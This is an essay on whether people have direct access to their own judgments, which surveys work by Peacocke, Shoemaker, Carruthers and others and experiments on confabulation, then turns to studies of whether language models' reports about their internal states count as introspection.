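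Silins makes a similar point about Evans. Someone who wonders whether she already believed in God should not find out by weighing the arguments for and against his existence, because she may end up with a new belief. Silins therefore claims only that a judgment is a guide to what a person believes after making it. He also points out that she can often answer from what she already thinks, without beginning a new inquiry.

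This restriction is reasonable for beliefs, which usually last long enough for someone to consult them, but it is less satisfactory for judgments. The clerk on the telephone could not tell directly that he had concluded that it was raining. If the caller had asked whether he thought it was raining, he could have looked up and said yes. He would then have made a second judgment with the same content. He might have been in an excellent position to know about the second judgment, but it would not have shown him that he had made the first. So people may be able to find out what they think whenever they ask themselves, even if they sometimes make a judgment without being able to tell that they are making it.

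### One act instead of two

Peacocke thinks a single act can be both the woman's judgment about the rain and her judgment about herself. The puzzle about transparency arises, according to Peacocke, because philosophers assume that the woman goes from the first judgment to the second.

She illustrates this with the task of thinking of something you have learned about Lincoln. You might judge that he was born in Kentucky. You don't then have to check that this is something you have learned, because you set out to think of something you had learned and took whatever you came up with to be that. Likewise, when the woman sets out to say what she believes about the rain, she understands in advance that whatever she judges will be something she believes. By judging that it is raining, she also judges that she believes it.

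Peacocke rejects Silins's claim that someone can judge something without believing it even for a moment. She describes a traveller who sees "34B" on her boarding pass and hurries towards gate 34B until she realises that this is her seat number. Peacocke says the traveller briefly believed that her gate was 34B. If judging always brings at least a momentary belief, then a person who uses the method can't be wrong about what she believes at that moment, though she may be wrong about what she believes over a longer time.

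The woman must still avoid supposing that it is raining and reporting her supposition as a belief. To explain how she does this, Peacocke borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's principle that someone who does something intentionally knows she is doing it. If the woman is intentionally trying to settle what is true, she is aware of doing *this* sort of thing rather than what she does when she supposes or imagines, even if she has no words for the difference.

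She must also understand what belief is. Peacocke imagines a man called Erraticus, who is as aware as anyone of what he is doing in thought. But when people ask him what he believes, he sometimes makes a supposition and reports it as his belief, and sometimes happens to make a judgment and reports that. According to Peacocke, even when Erraticus reports a judgment, he doesn't know that he believes it, because his erratic answers show that he lacks the concept of belief.

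Unlike Parent's account, this one explains how a person could tell judging from similar attitudes. But it relies heavily on Anscombe's principle. The farmer may set out to settle whether it is raining and end up only hoping that it is. She knows what she is trying to do, but the principle doesn't explain how she could notice that she has failed.

Peacocke's explanation also covers only judgments that people set out to make. Someone who glances through the window can make a judgment about the rain without setting out to. Peacocke says that a mother whose thoughts drift while she watches her daughter play tennis may come to judge that the girl has no real skill without knowing whether she judged this or merely entertained it. If she could not have found out directly even by stopping to consider, then the access principle is false.

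An agent that made no judgments could not complete Peacocke's procedure, since one of the steps is to judge something. It might always suppose instead of judging, as Erraticus sometimes does. Unlike Erraticus, it would have no judgments of its own to compare its suppositions with.

Matthew Boyle goes further than Peacocke. He holds that believing that it is raining and knowing that one believes it are two aspects of the same state, so when the woman says "I think it's raining", she only makes explicit what she already knew tacitly. Sebastian Rödl similarly holds that to judge that it is raining is already to be conscious of judging it. If this is right, nobody needs a method for finding out that she is judging. The view doesn't help an agent that makes no judgments, because such an agent has no judging to be conscious of.

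Boyle has to make the strange claim that someone with a belief she can't bring to mind also knows that she has it, but can't bring that knowledge to mind either. Peacocke finds this deeply counterintuitive, because people are sometimes surprised to discover what they believe. A defender of Rödl could similarly say that the clerk knew he had concluded that it was raining, but could not get at this knowledge while he was on the telephone. That would not save the access principle, which requires that he could *tell* what he had concluded.

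### The man who could only observe his own beliefs

Sydney Shoemaker has an influential argument for views like Boyle's. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, explains it through Shoemaker's example of George. George is as rational as anyone and knows what beliefs are, but he is "self-blind", meaning he can learn about his own beliefs only as other people do, from what he says and does. Shoemaker argues that no such person could exist.

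If George were self-blind, his evidence about the weather could show that it was raining while his behaviour suggested that he didn't believe it. It would then seem reasonable for him to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." But George is rational, so he would see that something is wrong with saying this. He would also understand that he should answer yes to "Do you believe that it is raining?" just when he would answer yes to "Is it raining?" He would therefore talk about his beliefs exactly as everyone else does, and nothing would show that he was self-blind. Shoemaker concludes that self-blindness isn't a real possibility, and therefore that having a belief and believing that one has it are not wholly separate.

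Parrott accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that George is impossible, but he denies that Shoemaker's conclusion follows. Two properties can be separate even if a certain kind of thing can't have one without the other. It may be impossible for a *rational* person to lack direct access to all her beliefs because of what rationality requires, and not because a belief contains knowledge of itself.

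Parrott describes noticing that he checks his locks unusually often and walks home fast, looking over his shoulder. This is good evidence that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe, but no evidence that it *is* unsafe. A rational person takes her beliefs to depend on her reasons for thinking them true. If she could learn of them only from her behaviour, she would have to treat each one as something she might hold for no good reason. Parrott argues that she must therefore have some other way of knowing what she believes. He thinks his account also better explains why people are sometimes ignorant of their beliefs or wrong about them.

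Parrott's explanation is the more cautious of the two, and it is enough to account for why George seems impossible. But it supports much less than the access principle. Parrott stresses that a rational person may lack direct access to some of her beliefs, and the same could be true of some of her judgments. George's case is also not evidence against the no-judgment hypothesis. He can answer questions about his beliefs correctly because he is already aware of what he takes to be true. An agent that took nothing to be true might give the same answers, but Shoemaker's argument would not explain how.

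George would at least know that he had learned of his beliefs by observing himself, but ordinary people may be wrong about how they know their own minds. In *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, Silins discusses an experiment by Brian Wansink and colleagues in which some people unknowingly ate from a bowl that slowly refilled itself. They ate 73% more soup than people with ordinary bowls, but said they were about as full. (Critics later found serious problems in Wansink's research, though Silins notes they did not directly challenge this experiment.) Wansink and colleagues suggest that people judge how full they are partly by looking at how much they have eaten. If so, participants who thought they were only reporting a feeling were also relying on what they had seen.

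Silins argues that a judgment about one's own mind can count as introspective even if it depends partly on perception or inference, so he doesn't infer that people never introspect. The woman may therefore be relying on the words in her head or the umbrella in her hand, even if she seems to know just by judging that she is judging.

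## The view that we only ever infer our own judgments

Peter Carruthers thinks that people find out about their own judgments only by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others, without noticing that they are doing so. On his view, everyone is in much the same position as the people who ate from the refilling soup bowls. If he is right, Access, the first premise of the argument against the no-judgment hypothesis, fails for most judgments, not only for the faint ones a person makes while slowly changing her mind.

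### One faculty for reading every mind

Carruthers defended this "interpretive sensory-access theory" in his book *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (Peters, 2014) reviews the book. The theory starts from how people understand each other. When a woman sees her neighbour glance at the sky and go back indoors for a coat, she concludes that he expects rain. She can't observe his expectation, only his movements and his situation. Psychologists call the capacity to draw such conclusions "mindreading", and Carruthers thinks people evolved a special faculty for it, which works on what they see and hear.

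Carruthers argues that the faculty we use to work out what other people think also produces our beliefs about our own thoughts. It has more evidence in our own case because it receives our feelings, mental images and inner speech, which he allows we know about without interpretation. But it doesn't receive our judgments. When a woman looks out of the window and concludes that it is raining, the faculty has to use clues such as the words "it's raining" in her head, the umbrellas in the street and her hand reaching for her own umbrella to infer that she has made this judgment.

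The theory easily explains how people could be mistaken about their judgments. The farmer may have the words "it's raining" in her head because she hopes for rain, and misread them as expressing a judgment. The clerk on the telephone has no words about the weather in his head, so the umbrella in his hand is his only evidence about whether he has judged that it's raining.

People could do this much interpreting without noticing it. Someone listening to a friend seems simply to hear what he means, although getting from the sounds to the meaning takes a great deal of fast, hidden work. In an interview with Ayan, *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, Carruthers says that people understand their own inner speech in the same way.

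Carruthers also explains why the result feels like direct knowledge. If a friend says "I want to help you", you have to work out whether he is sincere or joking. This would be much harder if you also had to work out whether he had interpreted his own mind correctly. It is simpler to assume that people know their own minds, as they generally do, and Carruthers thinks this assumption is built into the mindreading faculty. When people apply it to themselves, they get what he calls "the illusion of immediacy".

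Defenders of the theory can also answer both of Boghossian's reasons for thinking that we can't infer everything we know about our own minds. You know that you had a thought about lousy composers before it has time to affect your behaviour, but you can already interpret the words in which you thought it. The regress, in which each inference needs evidence that you must first know about, stops at words, pictures and feelings, which we know about without inference.

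An inference we don't notice is still indirect, because it relies on our words, behaviour or situation as evidence.

A footnote in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes* (Peters, 2014) explains that his theory doesn't cover judgments that are part of perceiving something, as when one sees a thing *as* a tomato. If the woman at the window sees the falling drops as rain, she may be able to tell directly that she takes it to be raining, but if she sees only umbrellas and concludes that it must be raining, she can't. The access principle still fails, because it covers both judgments, but this exception leaves people direct access to many of the simplest judgments they make.

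One might worry that the theory lets other people know a person's mind as well as she does. *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* illustrates the problem. Maya believes that climate change threatens civilisation, and Roman, who disagrees, tells her that she doesn't really believe it. If his view of her mind were as well supported as hers, she might take his word for it and stop arguing with him, because she would think they agreed. Carruthers can answer that Roman has less evidence than Maya, since he can't hear what she says to herself. Her evidence could give her the authority that people normally grant each other about their own minds, even if she has no direct access to the belief.

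Carruthers also argues that his theory is simpler than its rivals because it needs one faculty instead of two. He adds that if people had a separate faculty for introspection, some disorders should damage it and leave mindreading intact, or the reverse. He says that we don't find such disorders, and that autism, for example, limits people's understanding of both their own thoughts and other people's.

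This last point is weaker than it looks, because a theory with two faculties could also predict that the two kinds of difficulty will often occur together. Someone who doesn't understand what a belief is can't attribute beliefs to anyone, including herself, however direct her access to her own beliefs may be. Dretske's three-year-old Suzy is in this position.

### Judging without judging consciously

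Carruthers (2017) goes further and argues in *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* that judgments are always unconscious. This differs from the no-judgment hypothesis, because judgments must occur to be unconscious. On his view, the woman does conclude that it is raining, and her conclusion causes her to fetch an umbrella, but she is not conscious of concluding it.

One of Carruthers's arguments starts from two common theories of consciousness. According to the global workspace theory, a state is conscious if it is available to many of the mind's systems at once, including those for reasoning, deciding and speaking. Carruthers argues that if judgments were available in this way, the mindreading faculty would receive them too, and people would not need to interpret themselves. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious if the person is aware of being in it. Carruthers thinks this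 awareness must not depend on interpretation, and his theory implies that people have no such awareness of their judgments.

Peters accepts for the sake of argument that people know their attitudes only by interpreting themselves, but he denies that this makes the attitudes unconscious. A judgment could be available to many systems but not to the mindreading faculty, which Carruthers himself says evolved to use only certain kinds of information. As for higher-order theories, a person might be aware of a state merely as "*that* state", without classifying it as a judgment.

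This is a good reply to Carruthers, but it doesn't help defend the access principle. The woman might be conscious of her judgment in Peters's sense and still have to work out from other clues that it was a judgment and not a suspicion.

Carruthers's other argument is about inner speech, which he agrees is conscious. Suppose someone thinks over the weather and then says to herself "It will rain today". That sentence seems a good candidate for a conscious judgment. Carruthers argues that it can't be one:

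1. A judgment settles a question, so that the person can directly use the answer in reasoning and action.
2. A sentence in inner speech doesn't settle a question by itself, since a person can say "It will rain today" to herself without accepting it.
3. So the sentence is not the judgment.
4. The event that does settle the question is something else, which has no sound, look or feel.
5. People are conscious only of things that have a sound, look or feel.
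6. So nobody is conscious of the event that settles the question.

The fifth step conflicts with reports of thinking without words or pictures, which Carruthers explains as failures to notice or remember. The second step is also open to question, because a judgment, like a sentence said to oneself, doesn't do anything by itself. Judging that it is raining won't make the woman take an umbrella unless she also wants to stay dry. Perhaps the sentence "It will rain today" can be a judgment when she says it in the right frame of mind, even though the same words in a song would not be. Carruthers would answer that a judgment needs only the help of desires and other beliefs, whereas the sentence needs something further to make her accept it, which is the real judgment. The dispute is then about whether accepting the sentence is a separate event or just a way of saying it to oneself.

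Peters also objects that the theory may imply that thinking is impossible. Carruthers has written that judgments and other attitudes affect each other only through words and images, which the thinker then has to interpret. But interpreting them produces another judgment. If that judgment also had to be put into words or images and interpreted before it could affect anything, the process would never end. Carruthers can avoid this by allowing some judgments to affect each other directly, and elsewhere he does, restricting his claim to attitudes that are widely available for reasoning and decision.

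To test the restricted claim, Peters turns to a 1996 study by Fiona Scott and colleagues. They gave autistic children reasoning problems of the form "X is greater than Y, and Y is greater than Z, so X is greater than Z", and asked the children to justify their answers. Most of the autistic children failed a standard mindreading test, in which a child has to predict what someone with a false belief will do, but they did about as well as the comparison groups on the reasoning problems. Peters infers that the children's beliefs could affect each other, and that the children could report them, without help from the mindreading faculty. This is a difficulty for Carruthers, but a child who can't yet work out another person's false belief might still be able to interpret his own inner speech well enough to solve a puzzle.

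Peters's second piece of evidence is less convincing. In experiments published in 2008, Nathan DeWall and colleagues asked people to solve logic puzzles while counting how often a singer used the word "time". These people did worse than people without a second task. Others first thought about a former partner and then tried to put that person out of mind, which was meant to keep an unconscious process busy. They solved more puzzles than people without a second task. Peters concludes that the reasoning, and so the judgments involved in it, must have been conscious. But listening for a word in a song is likely to interfere with inner speech. Carruthers thinks inner speech is conscious and helps people reason, so he would also expect the counting task to make people do worse. The result with the former partner shows only that watching for unwanted thoughts doesn't use whatever people need for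 logic.

None of this helps the no-judgment sceptic. Carruthers can say that the woman knows indirectly that the hypothesis is false, as long as judgments are the best explanation of what she says and does.

### Stockings

Carruthers relies most on experiments in which people confabulate, giving a sincere but false account of their own minds. His theory predicts such mistakes, because anyone who has to interpret clues will sometimes misread them. But people get different things wrong in different experiments, and only a failure to tell *that* one is judging would refute the access principle.

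In the best-known example, which Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, researchers in a shopping mall pretended to carry out a consumer survey. They asked passers-by to compare four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. As *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* recounts, shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one. When the researchers asked them to explain their choices, nobody mentioned position.

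The shoppers were apparently wrong about why they preferred a pair, but they were right that they preferred it and about which pair it was. The researchers could not have discovered the effect of position without taking the shoppers' word for which pair they liked best.

It isn't even clear that any particular shopper was wrong about the reason for their choice. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that an effect on a group doesn't show what an individual could have known. Suppose, in round numbers, that of every 100 shoppers, 10 choose the pair on the far left, 20 the next, 30 the next and 40 the pair on the far right. If position had no effect, we would expect about 25 to choose each pair. So position accounts for only about 15 of the 40 choices of the pair on the far right, and nobody can say which 15. A shopper who chose that pair and denies that its position mattered may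 be right. Discovering the effect requires comparing many people's choices, which a shopper who chooses once can't do by introspection.

The shoppers' answers may also have been true but incomplete. Suppose one of them chose the last pair because it felt smoothest, and it felt smoothest because she handled it last. She would be right about why she chose it but would not know why it felt smoothest. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article about this experiment, makes a similar distinction. It argues that sceptics expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a mental process, when its proper object is the process itself, and that they confuse introspecting a decision with reasoning about it or looking back on it.

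People may be fairly good at reporting how they decide. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* reports five studies in which people made choices and then said how they had made them. The researchers used computer models to infer each person's method from their choices. Accuracy varied a good deal, but many people were highly accurate. They did better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted and better than informed observers. This counts against the idea that people explain their choices only with theories that any observer could apply. But Carruthers can accept these findings, since someone making a choice can draw on inner speech and feelings that no observer has.

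Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed in 1980 that the reliability of a verbal report depends on when and how one asks for it. People report reliably on what they are attending to if they say it aloud as they work, or soon afterwards, while it is still in short-term memory. They are much less reliable if they have to recall it later or explain it, because they fill the gaps with guesses. On this account, we would expect the shoppers to do badly, since they had to explain themselves, and the woman to do well if someone asked her at the window what was going through her mind.

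Someone who answers "it's raining" may be reporting exactly the words she was attending to, and Carruthers agrees that people know about those directly. But he denies that she can tell directly whether she was judging when she had those words in mind, so her answer does not show that people have direct access to their judgments.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an experiment that does concern *what* people think. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, they put the students in groups of three who agreed about busing, and added a fourth student to whom they had given arguments for the opposite side. He turned most of the students who had favoured busing against it. When the researchers then asked these students to recall their original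 opinion, on average they remembered having opposed busing all along, even though they knew that the researchers could check.

These students were badly wrong about what they used to believe but, as far as the experiment shows, right about what they believed when they were asked. Davies (2017), in *Self-knowledge, Deliberation, and Memory*, argues that failures of memory can explain much of what we take for failures of introspection, and their mistake seems a clear example.

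### Faces

Choice blindness is a harder case for defenders of direct access, because people are asked about their choices only seconds after making them. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and quickly chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but on three occasions he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), participants reported the switch in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

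If these people really didn't notice, they were wrong about *what* they had judged a moment earlier, not just about why. But they still knew that they had judged one of the faces more attractive.

Grassi and colleagues doubt that participants missed the switch. In earlier studies, researchers usually counted a switch as undetected if the participant didn't mention it. But a participant who sees the wrong photograph may stay silent because she assumes that she made a mistake, or because she doesn't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. If the magic trick is done well, it is also hard for her to insist that she chose the other picture, since photographs don't normally change in people's hands.

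Their own study consisted of two experiments, run on a computer rather than with conjuring. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer showed participants the picture they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds while a camera measured the participant's pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants which pictures had been switched. The second experiment had 23 participants and used women's faces, as Johansson and Hall had.

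In both experiments, people had noticed switches without mentioning them. Their pupils also widened more when the picture was wrong, whether or not they reported the switch. Grassi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly exaggerated choice blindness, and that participants were hesitant rather than blind.

The first finding supports this conclusion better than the second. A person's pupils can react to something she isn't aware of. If they widened at pictures she sincerely took to be her own choice, then something in her registered the mismatch without her knowing it, which is the sort of thing Carruthers would expect. There were also few data on the switches that matter most, since only 11 people in the first experiment provided pupil measurements for "no report" trials. And people who have just learned of a trick may exaggerate how much of it they saw through.

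Some participants may have changed their minds. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of research on consciousness, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly switched people's answers to a survey about moral questions. The switch changed the moral attitudes themselves, and the change lasted. Similarly, a participant who looks at the photograph in his hand and praises the woman's smile may come to find her the more attractive of the two. He would then be right about his current judgment, even though he is wrong about his earlier one.

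People may also combine direct access with interpretation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a study by Rebouillat and colleagues (2021), who tested choice blindness with a brain-computer interface. Participants' reports depended both on evidence from their own decision process and on the false feedback the experimenters gave them. This counts against the view that participants invented their answers entirely from what was in front of them. It doesn't establish direct access, though, because the inner evidence might have reached them as feelings or images that they had to interpret.

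### A trip to get a Coke

Carruthers's most dramatic evidence comes from patients who have had the main connection between the two halves of the brain cut, usually to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech. Michael Gazzaniga tested one such patient, Joe, in a van. He flashed the instruction "walk!" so that only the right half of Joe's brain received it, and Joe got up and left. When asked why, Joe immediately said he wanted to get a Coke from the house.

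Peters says Joe confabulated his intention. Joe was certainly wrong about why he stood up. He may also have been wrong about what he intended, if he had no wish for a Coke until he was asked. But he may have formed the intention as he found himself walking, and so did intend to get a Coke by the time he answered. Either way, the example concerns an intention rather than a judgment.

Joe's surgery also makes it risky to generalise from him. The half of his brain that answered the question had lost its normal access to what the other half had seen, and it relied on guesswork instead. This doesn't show that people with intact brains do the same.

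Carruthers can grant this and still argue that feeling that one knows one's own mind directly is not good evidence for direct access. Joe was sincere and had no sign that he was guessing, so a person can have this feeling when she is really interpreting herself. Defenders of the access principle who rely on how obvious their own judgments seem to them need an answer to this.

Peters thinks that other patients are a problem for Carruthers's view. People with anarchic hand syndrome have a hand that does things they don't intend. One woman was horrified when her left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth. Patients with utilisation behaviour act at odd moments, such as brushing their teeth in a doctor's office because a toothbrush is in front of them, but they see nothing strange in it. Anthony Marcel describes a man with both conditions at once, who was troubled by what his left hand did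 but not by what his right hand did. Peters argues that if the man knew his intentions only through one mindreading faculty, that faculty would have to be working for one hand and broken for the other.

This doesn't quite follow, because a single faculty could work properly and still reach different conclusions about the two hands if it received different feelings from each. Peters considers this explanation but prefers to attribute utilisation behaviour to damaged mindreading, for which there is some independent evidence. The case of the man with both conditions seems to be a reason to reconsider.

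Peters has a stronger objection to Carruthers's use of another experiment. In 1992, Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues asked people to lift whichever index finger they liked when they heard a click. The researchers used a magnet to stimulate one side of the brain, which made people more likely to lift the finger on the opposite side. Carruthers writes that the participants claimed to have been aware of deciding to lift that finger. Peters points out that the published paper reports only that 80% were unaware of any effect of the magnet on their choices, which again means that they didn't know why they chose as they did.

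### Whether confabulation spreads

Several philosophers deny that evidence of this kind undermines direct knowledge of one's attitudes. *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* lists Adam Andreotta and Sophie Keeling among them. Andreotta argues that neither the existence nor the pattern of confabulation shows that people can't introspect their attitudes. Keeling thinks that people confabulate because they feel obliged to be able to give reasons for what they think and do.

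Keeling's explanation fits the shoppers' behavior well. When someone asks a shopper why she prefers a pair of stockings, "I have no idea" sounds foolish, so she makes up a reason. She faces no such pressure to invent the preference itself, so her made-up reason doesn't suggest that the preference is made up too.

Some of Carruthers's evidence doesn't depend on people's explanations. Peters mentions studies by Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty in which the attitudes people reported depended on their posture, or on whether they nodded while listening to a message. Carruthers takes this to show that people interpret their own movements to find out what they think. If so, they could be wrong about what they judge now, not just why they judge it. But nodding may instead change what people think, and they may then report their new opinion correctly. To choose between these explanations, we would need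 to find out what the listeners thought without relying on what they said.

A defender of direct access can also allow that people sometimes interpret themselves. Perhaps the woman usually knows directly what she has concluded, and interprets herself only when she has forgotten, is distracted or has been asked for an explanation. Carruthers would object that this needs two ways of knowing where one would do, and that people can't tell which they are using. The second objection is fair, but it doesn't show that they always use the same one.

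A better test would change the words in someone's head without changing what she judges, and then immediately ask her what she has concluded. If she reported a judgment that matched the words instead of her real view, the result would support Carruthers's theory over its rivals.

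## Whether an agent's reports about its own reasoning can be trusted

Even if Carruthers is right that people only ever infer their own judgments, that alone is no reason to stop believing what they tell us about them. Doctors also have to infer the condition of a patient's liver, and we still trust many of them.

### What trust in a report requires

Suppose the woman comes away from her window and tells a friend, "I judged that it was raining because of the puddles." Her friend can trust this report only if it meets two requirements, which Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call faithfulness and grounding in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. To be faithful, the report must be likely to be true. To be grounded, it must also depend on what it is about, so that she would have said something else if she had reached a different conclusion or reached it in a different way. A fuel gauge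 stuck on "full" is right whenever the tank is full, but drivers shouldn't rely on it because its reading doesn't depend on the fuel level.

She must also be sincere, because someone with direct access to her own mind can know exactly why she reached a conclusion and still lie about it.

The two Cartesian principles would support trust in different ways. If infallibility holds, the woman is judging something whenever she sincerely says she is. The access principle doesn't guarantee this, as the farmer's case shows. It matters more for what a person leaves out. If the woman never mentions having judged that the sprinkler was broken, her friend may conclude that she didn't judge this only if she would have been able to tell that she had.

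### Expressing a judgment and describing one

When the woman says "It is raining", she expresses a judgment without mentioning one, and her friend can check what she says by going to the window. When she says "I judged that it was raining because of the puddles", she describes a judgment. Her friend can't check that description by looking at the weather, because it could be true on a dry day if a sprinkler made the puddles. The wording doesn't always show whether someone is describing a judgment, since people often say "I think it's raining" just to talk cautiously about the weather.

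If people lack direct access to their own judgments, that doesn't make the judgments they express any less reliable. The woman needs good eyesight and some sense to be right about the rain, but she doesn't need to know that she is judging. Dretske's Suzy can warn her mother that the dog is loose without having any idea what a judgment is.

The reliability of descriptions of judgments would vary more. The woman could still usually say what she thinks by considering the weather. Her claim to have *judged* that it was raining, rather than suspected or hoped it, would be only as good as her interpretation of her words, feelings and behaviour, which may be very good in ordinary cases and poor in the farmer's. The access principle never covered her explanation, "Because of the puddles." If she is giving her reason, her friend can ask whether puddles are good evidence of rain without knowing anything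 about her mind. But if she is saying what caused her judgment, she may be as wrong as the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings.

A whole chain of reasoning can also be either an argument for a conclusion or a description of how someone reached it. When a mathematician publishes a proof, she is giving an argument. Readers can check every line, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how she found it. But a committee investigating whether she copied it needs to know how she actually arrived at it, which they can't learn by checking the proof.

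If the no-judgment hypothesis is true, an agent's sentence "It is raining" expresses no judgment, though it could still be true. An agent that produced the sentence only when it rained would be useful in the way a barometer is. But the agent's report "I judged that it was raining" would always be false.

### Checking a report against what it reports

The woman's friend can test her account of her reasons by watching what she does when the reasons change. If she says that only the puddles convinced her, he can see whether she also expects rain when the sky is black and the street has no puddles. If her accounts keep passing such tests, he has grounds to believe her when he can't run one, whether or not she knows her reasons directly. Those grounds depend on whether the cases he can't check are like the ones he can, and people often want a report because they have no other way to find out someone's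 reasons.

Such checks are crude when the agent is a person, because nobody can rerun her judgment with a single influence removed. Researchers can do this with language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers. Researchers can run the same model many times on slightly different inputs, record its activations, and alter them partway through a run. They can then compare the model's statements about itself with what happened inside it.

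### Four definitions of introspection

Researchers disagree about what a model must do to count as introspecting. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a lenient definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helps to cause the report.

Comșa and Shanahan consider whether two answers from Google's Gemini models count as introspection. In the first, a model that had written a short poem about elephants claimed to have read it aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They attribute this claim to imitation of human writers and don't count it as introspection. In the second, a model correctly estimated that its "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, was low, citing the consistent and unadventurous style of its answers. They count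 this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting influenced the words and the words influenced the estimate.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a self-report can be accurate and partly caused by the state it describes without being introspective. In their example, an experimenter takes the temperature of a sleeping man who has a fever and shows him the reading when he wakes. If he then says that he has a fever, his report meets both conditions, but he hasn't introspected. They require introspection to be a way of learning about oneself that is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less.

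*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must causally depend on that state. This influence must be internal, so reading its own earlier output doesn't count. The model must also represent the state *as* its own before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about" and end with "love" because that is now the most likely next word. The answer would be correct, but the model would not have represented itself as thinking about love before giving it.

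Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, combine privileged access with what they call second-order computation, which means that the report must come from representations *of* the model's other representations. Using an internal state isn't enough. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations, but nobody would say it was introspecting on them. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring the model's states as such.

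The definitions come apart over this alarm, and over the clerk who can tell that he has judged that it is raining only by noticing the umbrella in his hand:

| Definition | The clerk with the umbrella | The alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Introspects | Introspects |
| Song and colleagues | Doesn't, because anyone in the room could do as well | Introspects only if outsiders can't do as well as cheaply |
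| Lindsey | Doesn't, because he relies on his behaviour | Probably doesn't, because it has no representation of the state as its own |
| Singh and colleagues | Doesn't, because he relies on outward evidence | Doesn't, because it involves no second-order representation |

Lindsey's requirement that the influence stay inside the model comes closest to direct access. None of the definitions requires a model to recognise its states every time, so a model could satisfy all of them and still violate the access principle.

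The most permissive definition may be enough for someone who only wants a trustworthy report. A man with a fever is right to tell his doctor about it, however he found out. Privileged access matters when we want to learn something from a model's report that we couldn't find out as easily ourselves.

### Predicting one's own answers

Song and colleagues tested whether models know their own temperature. They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always called their temperature high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. In a second study, each model was no better at estimating its own temperature than at estimating another model's, and no better than chance at either. The models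 apparently relied on the style of the sentence, which any reader could also use.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had more success by asking models to predict their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer to a prompt would be, then gave it the prompt in a separate session and compared the results. At first, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as good as always guessing the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it was right 49.4% of the time on sets of questions that the training had not included.

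A model that predicts its own behaviour might have learned to do so from examples alone, as any observer could. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B's predictions of its own behaviour had an accuracy advantage of 17% over GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions about itself changed too. Models still did badly at predicting properties of long outputs such as stories.

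Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do this by simulating itself, silently working out what it would answer and then reporting the second character. This resembles the transparency method, since the model finds out what it would answer by answering. It has the same limitation, because a fresh answer doesn't show how an earlier one came about. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but not that it would involve second-order representation.

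Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 open models' answers about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. They used pairs of sentences that differed in one small feature, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. A model "prefers" the sentence to which it gives the higher probability, meaning the one it is more likely to write. The researchers also asked each model, in eight different ways, which sentence was acceptable.

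Both methods generally picked out the grammatical sentence, but they often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then looked at 294 pairs on which the models were divided and found no sign of privileged access. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-twin trained the same way from a different random starting point.

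*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion rests on a failure to find an effect. It also suggests that questions about sentences may test something like comprehension, while probabilities test something like production.

The experiment also asked the models about English, not about themselves. A model that answers "the second sentence is unacceptable" is judging the sentence without describing its own probabilities. So the low agreement shows that the two ways of measuring a model's view can conflict, much as a person may sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but act as if they were not. This conflict is a failure of self-description only if the probabilities are the model's real view.

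### Planted thoughts

Lindsey tested whether a Claude model could detect changes to its internal state. To find a pattern of activations that stood for a particular word, he recorded the model's activations in response to a request to talk about that word and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, identify the thought correctly and stay coherent.

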